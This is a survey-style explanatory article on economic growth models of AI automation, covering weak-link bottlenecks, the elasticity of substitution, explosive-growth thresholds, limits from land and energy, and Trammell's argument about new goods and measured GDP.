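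In the second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks.

These numbers come from the March draft and have kept changing. The January draft put income in 2060 at 19 percent above trend if past patterns continue. In Charles Jones's slides from May 2026, that gain is 15 percent, and growth in the faster simulation reaches 13 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (July 2026) discusses a version with σ = 0.2 and reports that growth reaches 13 percent in 2040.

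Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number, Φ, which is approximately

Φ ≈ [h + x/(1 − σ)]/g,

where h is the rate at which people improve at their tasks (0.5 percent a year), x is the initial automation rate and g is the initial growth rate of total output (3 percent). Below 1, growth settles at a constant rate. Above 1, it explodes. In their full calculation, Φ is 0.95 if past patterns continue and 2.06 if all machines improve as computers did. Even at 0.95, growth would eventually reach 19 percent a year, but the transition is extremely slow.

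The first simulation is therefore close to the threshold, and a modest change in σ could move it to the other side. If the other numbers in the formula stayed the same, Φ would be 1.3 at σ = 0.5 and about 0.9 at σ = 0.2. A full recalibration would change other parameters too, but the available estimates of σ do not rule out either side of the threshold.

Charles Jones allows for both outcomes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026). He considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but expects weak links to delay the large gains. He thinks weak links may also bring the dangers forward, because someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link, such as the financial system. In the May slides, he predicts that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990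 and 2020. Conversable Economist summarizes his argument as predicting a modest effect on growth for a decade or two, which reflects his view of the timing more than of the eventual size.

The historical record can also be interpreted in more than one way. Electricity, engines and computers did not lift American growth above 2 percent a year. Jones suggests that they may have kept it from falling, in which case AI might also do no more than sustain growth.

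### Past automation as a guide to AI

Coey accepts the model as a way to measure past automation but doubts that parameters fitted to more than 40 years of data will hold for AI. AI could help scientists find and combine earlier discoveries, which would raise φ, the exponent for how past ideas affect new ones. It could also help them choose better experiments, so the same research spending would produce more. The model does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself faster than it improves anything else. The model also assigns each task entirely to people or to machines. If people and machines worked on the bottleneck tasks together, better machines would make those tasks more productive too.

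Bayesian Investor objects more specifically that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that learn many kinds of task. The post cites measurements of how long a task AI can complete, made by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. In November 2026 METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. Bayesian Investor expects similar progress in physical work, with robots matching a typical human worker around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Limits such as energy would then replace human labour as the main bottleneck.

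Most of that forecast depends on the robots, and METR's software tasks provide little evidence about them. Jones and Tonetti's automation rate also counts the tasks machines actually perform across the economy, which can lag far behind what they can do in a test. Jones's example is the self-driving car, which has taken more than 20 years to develop since the 2005 race organised by DARPA, the American military research agency. But a method that averages over decades would be slow to show a real change in the pace of automation.

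AI's progress is also uneven within a single kind of work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that in October OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. These success rates do not measure σ, which depends on how much research output rises when the first kind of task becomes cheap and the second does not.

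## If AI can do every task, does the bottleneck disappear?

When machines do 99 percent of tasks, the remaining human tasks still limit output. At σ = 0.5, the limit is 10,000 times what the same people could produce without machines. The limit disappears if machines can do every task at a worthwhile cost. The tasks are still complements, but the economy can build more machines for whichever task is holding back the rest, so doubling the number of machines can double the output of every task.

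Suppose two economies each invest 20 percent of their output and lose 5 percent of their capital to wear every year. In the first, machines do everything, and a unit of capital produces one unit of output a year. In the second, people still do 1 percent of tasks, and σ is 0.5. Both start with just enough capital to make 99 percent automation worthwhile, and both grow by 15 percent a year at first. After about 15 years, their growth rates are still close, at 15 and 12 percent. After about 40 years, the first economy is still growing by 15 percent a year. Output in the second has risen 50-fold, but its growth has dropped to 2.5 percent a year and is falling toward zero.

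### Automating goods production, research or both

Aghion and colleagues first consider what happens if machines take over all goods production. Output is then Y = A × K, and it grows at the rate

g + sA − δ,

where g is the growth rate of productivity A, s is the share of output invested and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Because A is in the formula, growth itself keeps accelerating as technology improves, although it stays finite at any date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I growth explosion. In his review of Aghion and colleagues, Trammell adds that A does not have to grow at a constant rate. A fixed number of human researchers, finding ideas ever more slowly, would still push the growth rate up without limit.

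The explosion can start slowly. If a unit of capital produces only a third of a unit of output a year, and A grows by 2 percent a year, the economy in the example above would grow by 3.7 percent a year at first. Its growth rate would take about 34 years to reach 10 percent.

In the second case, people still make the goods but machines do all the research. Knowledge increases by K × A^φ each year, where φ again measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. Aghion and colleagues show that if φ is above zero, output becomes infinite in finite time, which they call a Type II explosion. The reason is easier to see in a simplified version without capital, where the percentage growth rate of knowledge is proportional to A^φ. If φ is 0.5, each doubling of knowledge takes 71 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 10 years, infinitely many doublings fit into about 34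 years.

If φ is zero or negative, each doubling takes at least as long as the last, so the value of −2 that Jones and Tonetti use would rule out this explosion. AI might raise φ, since it could absorb far more existing knowledge than any human researcher. But Aghion and colleagues write that if good ideas are running out, AI "would not change what is in the pond".

If machines do all the work in both goods production and research, even a φ of −2 does not prevent a Type II explosion. Each doubling of knowledge (A) then requires about 16 times as many machines. But machines now build machines, so their number grows at a rate proportional to A. That rate doubles when knowledge doubles, so the next doubling takes half as long. Trammell writes in his review that this "could have been the paper's headline result", although the chapter never quite states it. He also answers the objection that infinite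 output is physically impossible by pointing out that constant growth forever is impossible too, yet economists still use models that contain it.

Trammell and Korinek (2023) put these and many other models into a common framework in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. In the table, σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. It becomes infinite if machines can do every task, even though the tasks remain complements.

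| Goods production | Research | Effect on long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | No new technology | Constant growth, driven by capital alone |
| σ above 1 | σ below 1 | Growth rate rises without limit |
| σ below 1 | σ above 1 | Infinite output in finite time if φ is above 0 |
| σ above 1 | σ of 1 or more | Infinite output in finite time, whatever φ is |
| Machines replace labour perfectly, but fixed land is a complement to everything else | Any | No lasting increase, because land limits output |

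The third row assumes that doubling research inputs doubles the flow of new ideas. Trammell and Korinek think economists have neglected the explosive cases mainly because they habitually study models in which growth stays roughly constant. Their survey gives the conditions for each outcome but does not estimate its probability.

### AI workers that an economy can multiply

For much of history, higher output supported more people, who produced more ideas. That link broke when birth rates fell in richer countries. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI could restore the link, because an economy could reinvest its output in AI workers as it already does in machines.

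Some estimates imply that doubling research inputs eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. Suppose that doubling all machines and AI workers would double output even without a gain in productivity. With the extra research, output rises to 2.5 times its original level, so the economy has increasing returns and its growth accelerates. On these estimates, growth would still accelerate if doubling machines and AI workers raised output by just over 60 percent before the productivity gain.

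Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument does not depend on new technology. They calculate that output can grow by 30 percent a year if an AI system that can do one person's work costs $15,000 and the economy invests 20 percent of its output. They base the $15,000 figure on a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. With an estimate ten times higher, they consider explosive growth unlikely at the hardware prices of the time. They expect those prices to halve about every two and a half years, but they leave out the cost of robots.

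Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that growth might be explosive for a while despite bottlenecks. If σ = 0.5 and people keep 10 percent of tasks, output can rise 100-fold. If that rise took about 18 years or less, growth would average about 30 percent a year or more. They consider this argument weaker than their others because it assumes practically unlimited AI labour. They estimate that all the world's computers at the time of writing could have run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers.

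The third version of "Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" calls explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" if AI can do nearly all work, and considers odds below 20 percent unreasonably low. It also gives about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen this century. The two estimates are consistent only if automation on that scale is almost certain.

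### Growth that follows computing power

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a less dramatic result. It assumes that computers can do any work with enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Restrepo, who has been on an advisory council at Anthropic since May 2025, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as energy production, must expand or become infinitely valuable if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, which might include crafts and hospitality, can stay at a fixed level without its price rising excessively.

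If only people did some bottleneck task, its value would keep rising until it was worth spending computing power on. Computers therefore end up doing at least part of all bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may remain entirely human. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is computing power and H is the computing power needed to replace all human workers. People and computers simply add to each other's output, so growth follows Q. People still earn wages, but never more than the cost of replacing them with computers, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

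Restrepo finds that automated science speeds up technological progress but does not cause a singularity. He takes the growth of computing power as given, so higher output does not lead to more computers. This removes the feedback that produces infinite output in Aghion and colleagues' model.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, doubt that computing power will keep growing so quickly. They report that annual improvement in microprocessors' performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. Better algorithms have compensated for much of this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, their gains were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in the computing power used to train language models.

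### Tasks that machines never take over

All these results assume that machines can do every essential task, which Aghion and colleagues note is widely debated. Thompson and colleagues respond that machines need only do enough tasks for output to keep growing without the others. This is true if the remaining tasks are supplementary. But with a CES function, every task is a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition, because its value rises without limit as the rest of the economy grows. So whether a few human tasks matter depends on whether people can do without more of them.

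Making the machines could also be a bottleneck. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Mookherjee and Ray in which robots can replace people in making goods. If making robots still requires people, robots raise the maximum level of output but cannot sustain growth. Growth continues only if, given enough capital, one robot can build more than one robot.

Machines must also be cheap enough to use. Thompson and colleagues cite a study estimating that employing people for tasks computer vision could already do would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Laws could keep people in some jobs too, for example by requiring human supervision in courtrooms and hospitals.

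Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such delays could spread out the gains enough to prevent explosive growth, but they think this is unlikely. With σ below 1, the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable, so even a steady pace of automation produces very fast growth near the end. The profits would also put pressure on governments to lift restrictions. This argument is strong if full automation eventually happens, but it does not apply if some essential task is never automated.

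### Services that people want from people

Some work may be valuable because a person does it. Computers play chess better than any human, yet people still pay to watch human champions. Restrepo replies that a large enough quantity of AI work can make up for the lack of a human. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI version of a team of the world's best therapists were available at any hour. Thompson and colleagues find this hard to apply to sport, where what matters is human struggle and achievement.

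Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much output could still grow if people kept insisting on humans for some services. They think people would do so for perhaps 5 to 10 percent of current tasks, and that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between consumer goods is about 0.7. The table shows the largest possible rise in output if everything else became unlimited and workers moved into the human-only services.

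| Share of tasks reserved for people | σ = 0.33 | σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89-fold | 36,000-fold |
| 10% | 32-fold | 3,200-fold |
| 25% | 8-fold | 128-fold |

They consider it very unlikely that a preference for human services will prevent explosive growth. The numbers support this for σ = 0.71. In the least favourable case, growth would average 30 percent a year only if the whole eightfold rise took no more than about eight years. All these gains are level effects, so the preference would still end growth eventually if σ is below 1 and people don't get better at the services.

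### Land, energy and materials

Full automation lets an economy accumulate labour, but it does not create more land. Thompson and colleagues point out that Restrepo's result also requires AI to replace scarce materials such as rare earths. Aghion and colleagues argue that natural laws could limit even a superintelligent AI. For example, computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants, which face thermodynamic limits, have improved only modestly.

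The importance of land again depends on σ. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Robin Hanson in which land is fixed but σ between land and other inputs is 1. In it, growth jumps from 4.3 to 45 percent a year when robots become cheaper than workers. In a model by Korinek and Stiglitz with σ below 1, land eventually stops growth and landowners receive nearly all income.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that such limits are still far away. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. By their figures, the Earth receives about 1,000 times as much solar energy as people use. They conclude that output could rise roughly 100-fold even without more efficient use of resources, enough for nearly two decades of growth at 30 percent a year. It is less certain whether factories, mines and power stations could expand that quickly.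 Erdil and Besiroglu cite China as a precedent, which sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent in its best years.

They judge it unlikely that scarce inputs would prevent explosive growth. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, is less confident, giving about a 1 in 3 chance that something in fixed supply will permanently hold back GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold. His candidates include natural resources, historical artefacts, fast transport routes, parts of governance and "the human touch".

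### New goods and measured growth

Trammell also argues that GDP could grow slowly even if machines did every task and nothing was in fixed supply. In a 2025 example, an economy makes a single good, and output grows 2 percent a year. A technological advance then automates all production and makes a second good possible. For 14 years, productivity in both grows 30 percent a year. People soon have enough of the first good and put all the extra capacity into the second, ending up with one unit of the first and 66 of the second, at equal prices.

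After that, productivity in the first good doubles every year, while productivity in the second stops growing. Each doubling of the first good's output halves its relative price, so its share of spending stays at 1/67. GDP therefore grows by 100/67, or about 1.5%, a year. Without the second good, GDP would double every year. The invention makes everyone much better off, but growth is lower than it was before automation.

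Better statistics would not change this result, because Trammell's example assumes perfect data. The result occurs because people change how they divide their spending as they get richer, whereas most growth models assume that they do not. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that measurement errors are unlikely to hide explosive growth, partly because official GDP estimates have shown little systematic bias, but Trammell's example does not depend on such errors.

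In his 2026 essay, Trammell models an economy in which one good after another becomes free and unlimited, while GDP grows at a constant rate. He compares this to books, where digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* are already free but people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. He suggests that new goods might improve more slowly than old ones because a wider range of goods spreads research more thinly, and because producers who learn by doing get little practice with goods they make in small quantities.

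Trammell distinguishes this from the usual argument based on Baumol's cost disease, in which growth slows because only people can do certain things. In his example, machines make everything. One critic replied that it is still Baumol's effect, because the result would be the same if the second good had always been possible but nobody had yet wanted it. The critic argued that the slowdown comes from people's tastes, so there is little reason to expect it to coincide with automation. Trammell agreed that the mechanism is basically Baumol's but disagreed about the timing, because the technology that automates production could also create goods that would otherwise never have existed.

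Even so, Trammell said in 2025 that he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the boost from automation. He thought it much more likely than not that sufficiently advanced AI would eventually push world growth above 10 percent a year, the rate that several East Asian economies sustained while catching up with richer countries.

In his 2026 essay, Trammell allows for far higher rates. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and he sees this as a low estimate of how fast machines could eventually copy themselves. His central case is therefore that a fully automated economy would grow at least a million times faster than today's. He still gives a 1 in 4 chance that growth in such an economy would peak at no more than ten times today's rate. Combined with the 1 in 3 chance of a fixed-supply bottleneck, this gives even odds that growth will ever exceed ten times today's rate.
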